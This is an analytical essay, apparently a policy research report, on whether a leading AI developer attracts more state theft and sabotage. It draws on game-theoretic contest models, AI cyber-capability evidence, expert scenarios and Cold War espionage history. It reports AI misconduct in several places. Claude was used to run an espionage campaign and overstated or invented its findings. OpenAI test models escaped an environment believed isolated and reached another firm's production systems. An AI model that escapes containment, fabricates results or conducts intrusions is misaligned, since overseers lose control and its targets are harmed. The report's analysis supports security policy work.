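Governments can also pay for part of the defence. In the equations of Díaz-García and colleagues, the outcome depends on each player's stake divided by its cost per unit of effort, so lowering that cost has the same effect as raising the stake. If the government paid two-thirds of the security bill, a company with $4 billion at stake would defend its model as if it had $12 billion at stake. It would buy $3 billion of security, paying $1 billion itself, and the chance of theft would return to 50 percent. The participants Gekker and colleagues consulted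 favoured public investment in measures that single companies can't justify commercially. They also wanted governments to share classified intelligence with developers and help vet staff, which a company couldn't easily buy.

Their most important priority was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Deterrence reduces the attacker's stake instead of raising the defender's. If the threat of retaliation cut the value of a theft from $12 billion to $4 billion, the odds would return to 50 percent with each side spending only $1 billion. In theory, this is much cheaper than matching the attacker's budget. But a government can only punish a thief it can identify, and Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making thieves harder to identify. Hackers increasingly use Chinese models, whose developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use of their products.

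### What the equations leave out

Intelligence services rank their targets and don't finely adjust spending on each one. On RAND's scale, promotion to the top list could raise effort a hundredfold, but a developer already on that list might see no change when its lead grows. Effort therefore rises in steps, not smoothly as in the contest model, and a slight lead could raise it greatly or not at all, depending on how close the developer was to the next step.

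Money also takes time to turn into effort. A government can give its hackers another billion dollars, but it can't quickly hire experienced operators or find unknown flaws in the exact software a developer uses. Developers likewise compete for a limited number of good security engineers. In the short run, some of the extra money on both sides pushes up salaries and prices.

Timing probably favours the attacker. In the equations, both sides choose their budgets at once, but in practice an intelligence service can reassign an existing team within weeks, while high-end security takes years to build. If both stakes jump from 4 to 12 while the developer's defences are still at $1 billion, the attacker's best response is to spend about $2.46 billion, which gives it a 71 percent chance of success. The odds return to 50 percent only when the developer's new defences are ready. This is the best argument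 for claim (b) from the contest model, because it holds even when the developer has as much at stake as the attacker and is willing to pay. It applies most clearly to a company that pulls ahead suddenly, since one that expects to lead can start building its defences early.

An attacker may need to succeed only once, by any route. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models this situation with a defender who has to hold every front. With many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage on each, and sometimes it surrenders without making any effort. If each of RAND's 38 routes to a model had a 98 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them held would be only 46 percent. Much of good security design consists of turning separate fronts into successive layers, which help the defender because an attacker has to get through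 all of them. Four independent layers that each stop half of all attempts would let through only one in 16.

Spending may also be more or less decisive than the basic contest assumes. In *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, Sahm (2022) raises each side's spending to a power r before comparing the two. As r rises, luck matters less, and at high values the bigger spender nearly always wins. Sahm shows that the side with the larger stake wins more often as r rises, until r reaches 2. With stakes of 12 and 4, the attacker succeeds 63 percent of the time if r is one-half, 75 percent if r is 1, and 83 percent if r is 2 or more. Nobody knows the right value for espionage, so the percentages above are much less reliable than their direction of change.

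### How AI changes the cost of attack

AI can change the chance of theft even if neither side's stake changes. If it makes attack and defence cheaper by the same proportion, both sides can do more for the same money and the chance of theft stays the same. But if only the attacker's costs fall to a third, starting from equal stakes of $4 billion, the chance of theft rises to 75 percent, the same as if the attacker's stake had tripled. The attacker's spending falls from $1 billion to $750 million. Claim (b) could then be false about budgets even though the developer's security falls behind.

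The attackers who used Claude against about thirty organisations, in a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, showed how much human labour AI can replace. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people contributed only 10 to 20 percent of the effort. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and made a handful of confirmed intrusions.

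These figures would imply that attacks had become five to ten times cheaper if human labour were the only cost. The real saving was surely smaller, because the group also had to build the system that directed Claude, and its operators had to check the results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that did not work. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) noted that experts had questions about Anthropic's report. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude.

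Later cases did not depend on an American company's account of its own product. Lee describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli security firm Dream investigated. Over four days, up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an intrusion with AI agents had taken place. A Taiwanese firm, TeamT5, also found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. Volume is a weak measure of danger, however, because a well-defended company can withstand thousands of clumsy attempts.

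Tests give a cleaner measure of the trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at 80 percent reliability. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time was eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a study by Lyptus Research, which used ten security professionals for comparison and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in the spring, then clearly exceeded AISI's trend.

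In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per full attempt (*Sovereign by necessity?*). The models were also noisy and fairly easy to detect. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had, in every completed run and without human help, broken into a test network that had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers would get less help than AISI did, but someone who stole the weights could get just as much.

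The most important finding for budgets may be that AI attackers can now make good use of more money. Until recently, most models got stuck early, and running them longer mainly added cost. Since November 2025, AISI and the security company Irregular have found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens. An intelligence service that can't hire another hundred hackers may therefore be able to buy more computing time, which partly answers the earlier objection that money doesn't readily turn into effort. As that happens, attack spending should respond to a bigger prize more nearly as the equations predict.

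It is less certain how much AI lowers the cost of stealing a well-guarded model. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A frontier developer should have few of these, though AISI's December result makes that less reassuring. And if RAND's experts are right that top-priority attackers put most of their extra effort into recruiting people and gaining physical access, cheaper hacking reduces only part of the attackers' costs.

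### How AI changes the cost of defence

A model that can find a way into software can also find the flaw first and repair it. A two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended in August 2025 with competing systems that could find and patch flaws in real open-source projects on their own. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite security providers who report that AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes, and an IBM study in which heavy users of security AI saved an average of over $2 million per breach.

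These results are harder to turn into a cost ratio than the attack figures. IBM's heavy users may have been better run to begin with, and neither DARPA's contest nor Big Sleep shows how much safer a whole organisation becomes. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. An attacker can use a flaw at once, whereas a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine without breaking anything.

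AI also helps some organisations more than others. The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its capabilities, so it is too simple to say that attackers have the advantage. By that reasoning, AI should help a rich, technically skilled company far more than a hospital with old computers. Frontier developers are about as well placed as anyone to benefit, but their suppliers may not be, and an attacker can reach a developer through a supplier.

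### Defending a model with the model itself

A sole leader has the best model, which its attackers lack. The leader can use thousands of copies to search its own code for flaws, watch its network and test its defences, and it can start before releasing the model to anyone else. This advantage grows with the lead. If a lead triples the model's value to the attacker but also makes defence a third as expensive for the leader, the two effects cancel out in the contest and the chance of theft does not change.

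How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly the attackers' tools catch up. AISI found that the most capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier in cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means the leader's model could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open model could. That advantage is useful but hardly decisive, especially as the leader would have to find and repair its flaws within those few months and then repeat the work with each new generation.

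An attacker may not have to wait even that long. The group behind the 2025 campaign that Anthropic reported rented access to Claude. To keep its advantage, a leader has to withhold its best model or strictly control who uses it, and either choice reduces its revenue. A sole leader can make that decision alone. If several companies have equally capable models, an attacker turned away by one can try the others, and each company has a commercial reason not to be the most restrictive.

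Better software defence also leaves other routes open to attackers. An AI monitor might notice an employee copying unusual files, but it can't stop a researcher from describing a training method in conversation. The defending model needs broad access to the company's systems, which creates another risk. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of what the company believed was an isolated environment and reached another company's production systems. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

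A strong private model probably gives a sole leader an advantage against hacking, but the leader must keep renewing it. That advantage is a poor reason to postpone slower measures such as isolated networks and staff vetting. A thief who gets the weights anyway can use the same model to plan the next break-in, and the leader then loses its defensive advantage along with its lead.

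## Expert judgement and scenarios: one project or several

In the contest model, effort depends on what each side stands to win or lose, but real governments also act on fear and on guesses about a rival's intentions. Several people who have worked at AI companies or studied their security have tried to predict how foreign states would treat a leading AI project. They based their judgements on interviews, war games and general reasoning, and none of them measured how much effort a state spends on one developer compared with another.

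### Merging the Western projects

The most direct comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, updated in March 2025. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Centralising into one project would mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one, so a government decision would create the sole leader.

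A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one of several projects and could draw on the best security the US government has. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that, other things being equal, its security would be stronger. But a single project might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, leaving less time to build defences.

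A very large project could even give intruders more ways in than the companies it replaced, because some weak points multiply with the number of staff and buildings. A commenter on the online version of the note objected that, for the same total resources, a single project should have fewer weak points, since it has one set of software to check instead of three. A co-author replied that the total might grow, for example if three labs with 100 employees each became a national project with 1,000. The objection holds if resources stay fixed, but a national project meant to beat China would probably expand.

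Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that states would put more effort into stealing them, and they leave open which effect is larger. They expect centralising to reduce the risk of theft by weaker attackers more than the risk of theft by China, which is among the most capable attackers and has a stronger motive because it is racing the United States.

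RAND's security levels help show how this could happen. Suppose separate companies would stay at SL3 but a single project would reach SL4. The project could then probably stop most standard state operations, which would shut out nearly all criminals and most countries. But if the merger also led China to make the project a top priority, China would attack with OC5 resources. An SL4 system probably couldn't stop that attack, so China's chance of success might not fall at all.

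A commenter objected that if theft becomes harder for everyone, that should discourage China at least a little too. The author agreed, but replied that the same added difficulty discourages a skilled thief less than an unskilled one. Centralising might also make China less likely to reach AGI first by its own efforts, which would give it another reason to steal.

Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising but are very uncertain. They oppose it mainly because they think it would concentrate too much power, so their conclusion is little evidence of which arrangement would better prevent theft.

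### Whether centralising itself provokes attacks

Another commenter questioned whether a single project would be a more tempting target. What a thief gains depends on what the model can do, so the commenter wanted to compare one project with several companies at the same level of capability. The commenter reasoned that a thief would then gain the same amount from either, and that theft from the single project should be less likely because its security would be better. A single project might reach that level sooner, but the commenter would count this as a separate drawback.

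One of the authors replied that China would still try harder against a central project, because the American decision would give Beijing more reason to believe that AGI is the one thing that matters and that the United States is out to dominate. The commenter found this plausible but would not call it an incentive, since it did not seem to appeal to China's self-interest. The authors changed "incentive" to "motivation".

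A government that is unsure how valuable AI is may raise its estimate when a rival commits to a national programme, which would give it more reason to steal the technology. This effect is limited by how much doubt the government still has. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, points to China's plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure and suggests that China might already be about as committed as it could be. A year later, Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building AGI, which suggests that an American project could still change their minds.

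The reason for centralising would matter too. The commenter pointed out that a government might centralise to make the technology safe, which would send a different message from trying to beat China. The author agreed but thought the safety motive much less likely.

This argument applies only weakly to a company that pulls ahead commercially. Its lead shows that it is good at building models, but not that Washington has staked its security on AI. So even if a national project would provoke extra attacks, a sole commercial leader with equally capable models might not.

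Some commenters also doubted that earlier attacks would do much harm, because the first models a thief could steal would be less dangerous. The author agreed that weaker models matter less, but was not confident that strong security would be ready before the dangerous models arrived. An early intruder might also still be inside the network when those models arrived.

### Protecting two to five developers

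If the US government could protect several companies as well as one, the main security argument for merging them would disappear. A critic of the note doubted that it could, because overall security would be only as good as the weakest project's, and more projects would mean more people who could talk or spy. One of the authors replied that several projects need not be as secure as a single one, as long as each is secure enough. The author expected that the government could bring two to five projects to SL4 and maybe SL5, and added that a national project might employ just as many people.

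However, "secure enough" becomes a stricter standard as the number of projects grows. If five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23 percent. To bring that down to 5 percent, each company has to reduce its risk to about 1 percent. This assumes that a state can attack all five as hard as it would attack one. If its best teams are scarce, the difference in risk between one project and five is smaller.

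Nobody in the exchange estimated what this protection would cost or how many specialists it would need. Hadshar and Davidson say they are not security experts and list this among the main ways they could be wrong.

### Aschenbrenner's two curves

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a much greater espionage threat in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that AI would become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". He expected that China, once it understood the importance of AGI, would commit billions of dollars and thousands of people, more than RAND's upper limits for a top-priority operation.

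Aschenbrenner's argument resembles claim (b), that effort against a leader grows faster than its security can. He thought China was probably not yet fully convinced about AGI, so American companies only had to stay ahead of its current efforts. But he expected those efforts to grow, and thought that protecting weights against them would probably take many years of preparation. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme, if that were its top priority, and that reducing the risk below 10% would take something like a government project. *The Project* predicted that the leading labs would merge into a national effort, more or less voluntarily, by 2027 or 2028.

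These essays concern the whole American frontier. Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to be far ahead of everyone else, and he did not ask whether one of them would suffer more if it were alone. But he argued that security that slows research by 10 percent may hurt a company competing with equals, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. A sole leader can accept the delay more easily, so his argument implies that near-peers are more likely to neglect their security.

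He also considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent than protecting weights. He estimated that stealing the secrets would be worth as much to China as having at least ten times the computing power. He predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

It is hard to tell whether he was right. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and they aren't. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Leaks could explain the small lead, but so could Chinese skill, distillation and published research.

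In December 2026 the leading American developers remain separate companies. The government may yet merge them by 2028, but security at OpenAI and Anthropic is still far below what Aschenbrenner wanted.

Aschenbrenner's critics attack different parts of his argument. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for leads to last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If leads are that short, an intelligence service has little reason to reorganise around whichever company is ahead. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a struggle for national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. This resembles the worry that a national project would provoke attacks.

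### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional account of how AI might develop, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of other companies. The best Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind it.

In the story, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and regularly steal algorithmic secrets. By mid-2026 China is also planning to steal the weights, but its agencies think they may have only one chance, so they have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one while OpenBrain's security improves. China waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, a model OpenBrain has just shown to the US government. Russia tries too, but it has waited too long and has not infiltrated the right places.

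OpenBrain is the obvious target in the story because it is so far ahead of the other developers. A rival three months behind OpenBrain would be only three months ahead of DeepCent, so stealing its model would gain China half as much as stealing OpenBrain's, and a rival nine months behind would offer nothing. The scenario therefore illustrates what happens if a leader is far ahead of its competitors, but it is not evidence that real leaders are.

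*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the security assumptions and defines each level as a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in less than two months. In the forecast, leading companies stay at level 2 until 2026, when most gain a stronger reason to improve. Their models can then speed up AI research, so a six-month lead over China can compound and is worth protecting. As in the contest model, a more valuable lead raises both the defender's and the attacker's stakes.

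The defenders still respond too slowly. Dean expects moving from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months even with a top-priority government effort, and in the scenario this effort is partly a response to the theft. He also assumes that in 2026 about 1 percent of the leading American company's staff with access to its most sensitive research are leaking it. With about 2,000 such employees, that would be 20 people. Security professionals he polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

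The scenario's date for the theft has not yet arrived, but some of its other assumptions can be compared with events.

| | Assumed in *AI 2027* for 2026 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's margin over other American developers | 3 to 9 months | leading developers close together by late in the year |
| China's distance from the leader | about 6 months | 6 to 9 months in Sacks's estimate, less on some tests |
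| Chinese AI research | begins to merge into one national effort | at least seven strong developers |
| Leader's security | SL3 by the middle of the year | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December |

AI 2027 was nearly right about security and about China's distance from the frontier. It was less accurate about the leader's margin, which matters most for whether China would concentrate on one company. In July 2025 its authors added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could replace the best human programmers, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

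### Gladstone's warning about existing spies

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and people inside AI companies. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, and advised the US government to assume that China knew all their algorithmic secrets. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

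Outsiders can't check most of this because the sources are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted. People with classified experience may well know of thefts that never became public, though Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case.

The specialists described a scenario in which an American lab comes noticeably close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks. China sees this, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab and lets Chinese companies finish the work. In this scenario, China acts when a lab approaches a certain level of capability, so the first lab to do so is attacked first. A second lab that got equally close would presumably be next.

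Later events neither confirm nor refute the report. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which the companies might have needed less if they had already received every American training method. But a company short of chips could want both distillation and stolen methods, and an intelligence service might not share what it stole with companies. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios in June that China could have very good models that it keeps private. If so, comparisons of public models would not show how much China had stolen.

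### Why sabotage depends on the lead

A rival can also respond to a leading project by trying to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state makes a bid for sole dominance through AI, other states can disable its project with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, physical attacks, and that each side holds back because it knows this. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to nuclear deterrence. It presents MAIM as a description of a situation that may soon exist, not as a call for attacks.

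An attacker's gain from sabotage depends on the developer's lead over its rivals in a way that its gain from theft doesn't. A thief gains whatever advantage the stolen model has over its own, even if two other companies have equally good models. A saboteur gains only if the victim's country loses ground, which won't happen if another company there can take the victim's place.

Suppose an attack stops a developer's research for six months, and everyone else continues at the same speed. The country's best model stops improving until the developer recovers or the runner-up catches up. The delay is therefore the length of the outage or the developer's lead over the runner-up, whichever is shorter. In the invented examples below, the attacking state's own best model is 12 months behind.

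| Developers in the target country | Months gained by one theft | Months of delay from one act of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 12 months ahead of the runner-up | 12 | 6 |
| Leader 3 months ahead of the runner-up | 12 | 3 |
| Three level leaders | 12 | 0 |

If three equally advanced developers are all attacked, and each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, a thief has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one model, while a saboteur has only a 12.5 percent chance of stopping all three. Having several equal developers therefore protects a country much better against sabotage than against theft. Participants in the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note also agreed that a single project could be much easier to stop than many.

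Part of the effort against a sole leader might therefore go into sabotage that would make little sense against one of several equals. This is one of the better theoretical reasons to believe claim (a), that leading itself attracts extra effort. It also matters for defence, because limiting how much data can leave a building does little to stop sabotage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that sabotage alone could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

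One objection is that evenly matched developers may share chip suppliers, power equipment or data centres, so one attack could delay them all. Hadshar and Davidson mention a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow American AI development, which would hurt the whole industry whoever was ahead.

Harris and Harris also think sabotage is just as likely if the United States leaves AI to private companies as if it starts a national project. This view fits the argument above if one company is well ahead, but not if several are about to reach superintelligence together. They add that an attack on a data centre may stop a project from improving or using its model but leave the model intact, since the owner can keep copies. Sabotage would then only delay the project, and its victim might retaliate.

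A saboteur also has to know when a project is becoming dangerous. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project, because it would use so much energy. But electricity use doesn't reveal how good the models are, so a state might attack too early or too late.

A central project may also be harder to damage. In *AI 2027*, the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent that do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into one closely guarded zone without outside connections. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

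### What divides the authors

All of these authors who assess company security think AI companies can't yet withstand a state's best effort, and most expect the companies would need government help to do so. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) similarly concludes that protecting weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of authors suggests, because they draw on each other. Harris and Harris build on Aschenbrenner's essays and credit Hendrycks for some of their points, while Aschenbrenner and Dean both rely on RAND's account of what state-proof security would require.

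These writers disagree mainly about what makes a state put more effort into intrusion. Aschenbrenner, like Harris and Harris, assumes that sufficiently capable AI will attract an all-out effort however the industry is organised. If so, merging the companies would improve their defences without provoking many more attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think the merger itself could provoke them, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang emphasise a visible bid for dominance as the trigger.

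If capability alone attracts intrusion effort, states single out a sole leader only until another developer reaches the same level, and then they target both. Developers are currently so close in capability that claim (a) would be true for only a few months at a time. A lead attracts extra effort only if states also care who else has an equally capable model, as a saboteur does.

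## The historical record: espionage against other technology leaders

States have had to choose between espionage targets in other technologies too, and some of their files are now public. One of the oldest known examples is a theft from a sole supplier. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century with help from the Byzantine emperor Justinian, and China lost its monopoly on the silk trade. Nobody knows what Justinian spent on the theft or what else he considered stealing. The cases since 1940 are better documented, and they range from a single project without a rival to a race among many companies.

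### The atomic bomb

The American and British atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the closest historical match to a sole leader, but Soviet intelligence found it before it had much of a lead. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent in the British government passed on the findings of the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists who had advised the government that a uranium bomb was feasible. At about the same time Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British project, volunteered to spy for the Soviets. British research was then at least as advanced as American research. The Soviets used the good sources they had in Britain, and nothing suggests that they compared the two countries and chose the front-runner. When the centre of the work moved to the United States, Fuchs moved too, and from August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

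Moscow had built a network in the United States for other purposes before the atomic bomb became a priority, so it could reassign people to the bomb, much as RAND expects of hackers today. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet espionage there was sporadic in the 1920s and mostly concerned anti-Soviet exiles. After the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1933, Soviet officers could work from an embassy and consulates. Stalin reportedly knew about the Manhattan Project long before Harry Truman did (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

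Soviet intelligence gave the American bomb project the code name Enormoz, but Stalin kept his own bomb programme small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. He then put Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of a crash effort. That autumn Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk in Ottawa, and Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier, both defected, and Moscow suspended contact with much of its North American network. The Soviet Union thus lost much of its ability to spy on the United States just as the United States became the obvious sole leader. Stalin surely wanted the bomb more in 1946 than in 1942, but anyone judging by the number of active agents would probably conclude the opposite.

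A monopoly may also make recruiting easier. Haynes explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* that some of the spies were communists, while others thought they could prevent a nuclear war by making sure no nation had the bomb to itself. The Federation of American Scientists likewise suggests that some acted to create a balance of terror. This motive exists only when there is a sole leader. Spies who have it volunteer and may not want money, which makes an operation cheaper. A state could therefore get far more from spying on a sole leader without spending more.

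For decades, historians attributed the Soviet Union's rapid development of an atomic bomb to three spies in the Manhattan Project. The Moscow Times describes a fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the American bomb's design between 1944 and 1946 and remained unknown for 70 years.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated the following year that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of November 1950). Estimates have changed little since. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions about two years for the atomic spies together. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin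 and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. These are all judgements about what would have happened without the spying, and the later writers knew of the earlier estimates.

If the spies saved one to two years, they cut the American nuclear monopoly from five or six years to four. Soviet scientists thought even that gave the spies too much credit. When former intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information was behind the success of the Soviet bomb, the scientists published the secret record. They admitted that the intelligence had spared them false trails, but it had left many questions that they had to answer themselves. They also needed uranium and reactors, which no document could supply. History Today considers the time saved insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades.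 That seems right only if the United States would have done nothing with another year or two of monopoly, which nobody can be sure of.

### The Soviet Union's shopping lists

In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. They are a main source of what is publicly known about the system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) published many of the Soviet figures. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so the report's descriptive language is less trustworthy than its figures.

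Design bureaus in twelve Soviet defence industries asked for particular Western documents or equipment. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, then compiled these requests into lists, set priorities and maximum prices, and divided the work among the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU and other collectors. Many entries named a company, and some named a person. In one entry from the mid-1970s, the VPK asked the KGB for technical documents on IBM's 370 series of computers, which the Soviets were copying.

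In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors met about a third of them at least in part. It set aside half a billion roubles a year for purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. That averaged about $400,000 per request, not counting salaries, but the VPK approved about $140,000 for documents on the space shuttle's control system and more than $3.5 million for a torpedo. One year's fund would be worth over $5 billion today, enough for about five operations at the top of RAND's scale, but the Soviet Union spent it on thousands of modest ones.

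The best spies worked on a small part of the Soviet list of requests. About 90 percent of the 100,000 documents the Soviet system collected each year were unclassified. Of the requests they had fully met, the Soviets judged only 5 to 10 percent to be the most significant for their military research, and the intelligence services supplied about 90 percent of those. Some 60 percent of the most significant items were of American origin, although the collectors did not necessarily obtain them in the United States. At least a dozen Western countries were sources of some material. The leading country thus drew most of the important collection effort, partly through allied countries where its technology was easier to get.

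The Pentagon also compared the largest American defence contractors of 1983 with the companies that Soviet requests named most often. Of the sources on these cases, this comparison comes closest to showing how a state divides its attention among competing firms.

| Company | Rank by value of US defence contracts | Rank by Soviet requests |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 4 | 1 |
| Boeing | 5 | 2 |
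| Lockheed | 6 | 3 |
| Rockwell International | 3 | 4 |
| McDonnell Douglas | 2 | 5 |
| Westinghouse Electric | 14 | 6 |
| Martin Marietta | 12 | 7 |
| General Dynamics | 1 | 8 |
| Allied (Bendix) | 27 | 9 |
| Du Pont | 80 | 10 |

The six biggest contractors are all among the Soviets' top eight, so size explains a good deal. These companies were near-peers in many fields, and the Soviets wanted something from each. The exception is Du Pont, which was only the 80th-largest contractor but had invented Kevlar, and the Soviets collected documents on that fibre for their missiles. A company that makes something nobody else does may well attract more requests than its size suggests, as claim (a) predicts. But the evidence is thin, because the ranking covers only selected periods and counts how often requests named a company, not how much the Soviets spent on it.

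The thefts saved time on particular projects. According to the Department of Defense, they cut up to two years from research that was already advanced and as many as five years from early-stage research. Soviet officials credited documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar with saving five years. Managers tended to inflate such savings. The time needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same, but the weapons became more sophisticated.

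The Soviet Union as a whole did not catch up. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. A Pentagon study in the late 1980s still found the United States equal or superior in 25 of 31 major weapons systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080A processor closely enough to keep its part number, but the Department of Defense expected later chips to take much longer to copy, because they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master each processing step. It predicted that the gap in microelectronics would widen.

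### East Germany's stolen productivity

Most estimates of what espionage achieves come from people with a stake in the answer. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured its effect statistically, using the records of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. The Stasi's database lists the date, source and keywords for almost every piece of scientific and technical information that its informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 items to 16 industries.

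For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, which is the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. They then tested whether the gap between West and East Germany narrowed more after the Stasi had received more information about that industry. In simplified form, the relationship they estimated is:

change in the gap over the next three years = β × (items received over the past three years ÷ the industry's output in East Germany) + other factors

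A negative β means that espionage narrowed the gap, and Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper put β at −0.049. The other factors include the initial size of the gap, patents as a stand-in for each side's own research, and fixed differences between industries and between years.

The Stasi might have spied hardest on industries that were about to catch up or fall behind anyway, which would distort the estimated effect of espionage. "Industrial Espionage and Productivity" checked for this by using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and separately by examining what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave a larger effect than the main estimate. The paper also tested whether the information the Stasi collected predicted how 18 other rich countries performed against West Germany. East Germany did not share its secrets with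 those countries, so there should have been no effect, and the paper found no significant effect in 17 of the 18.

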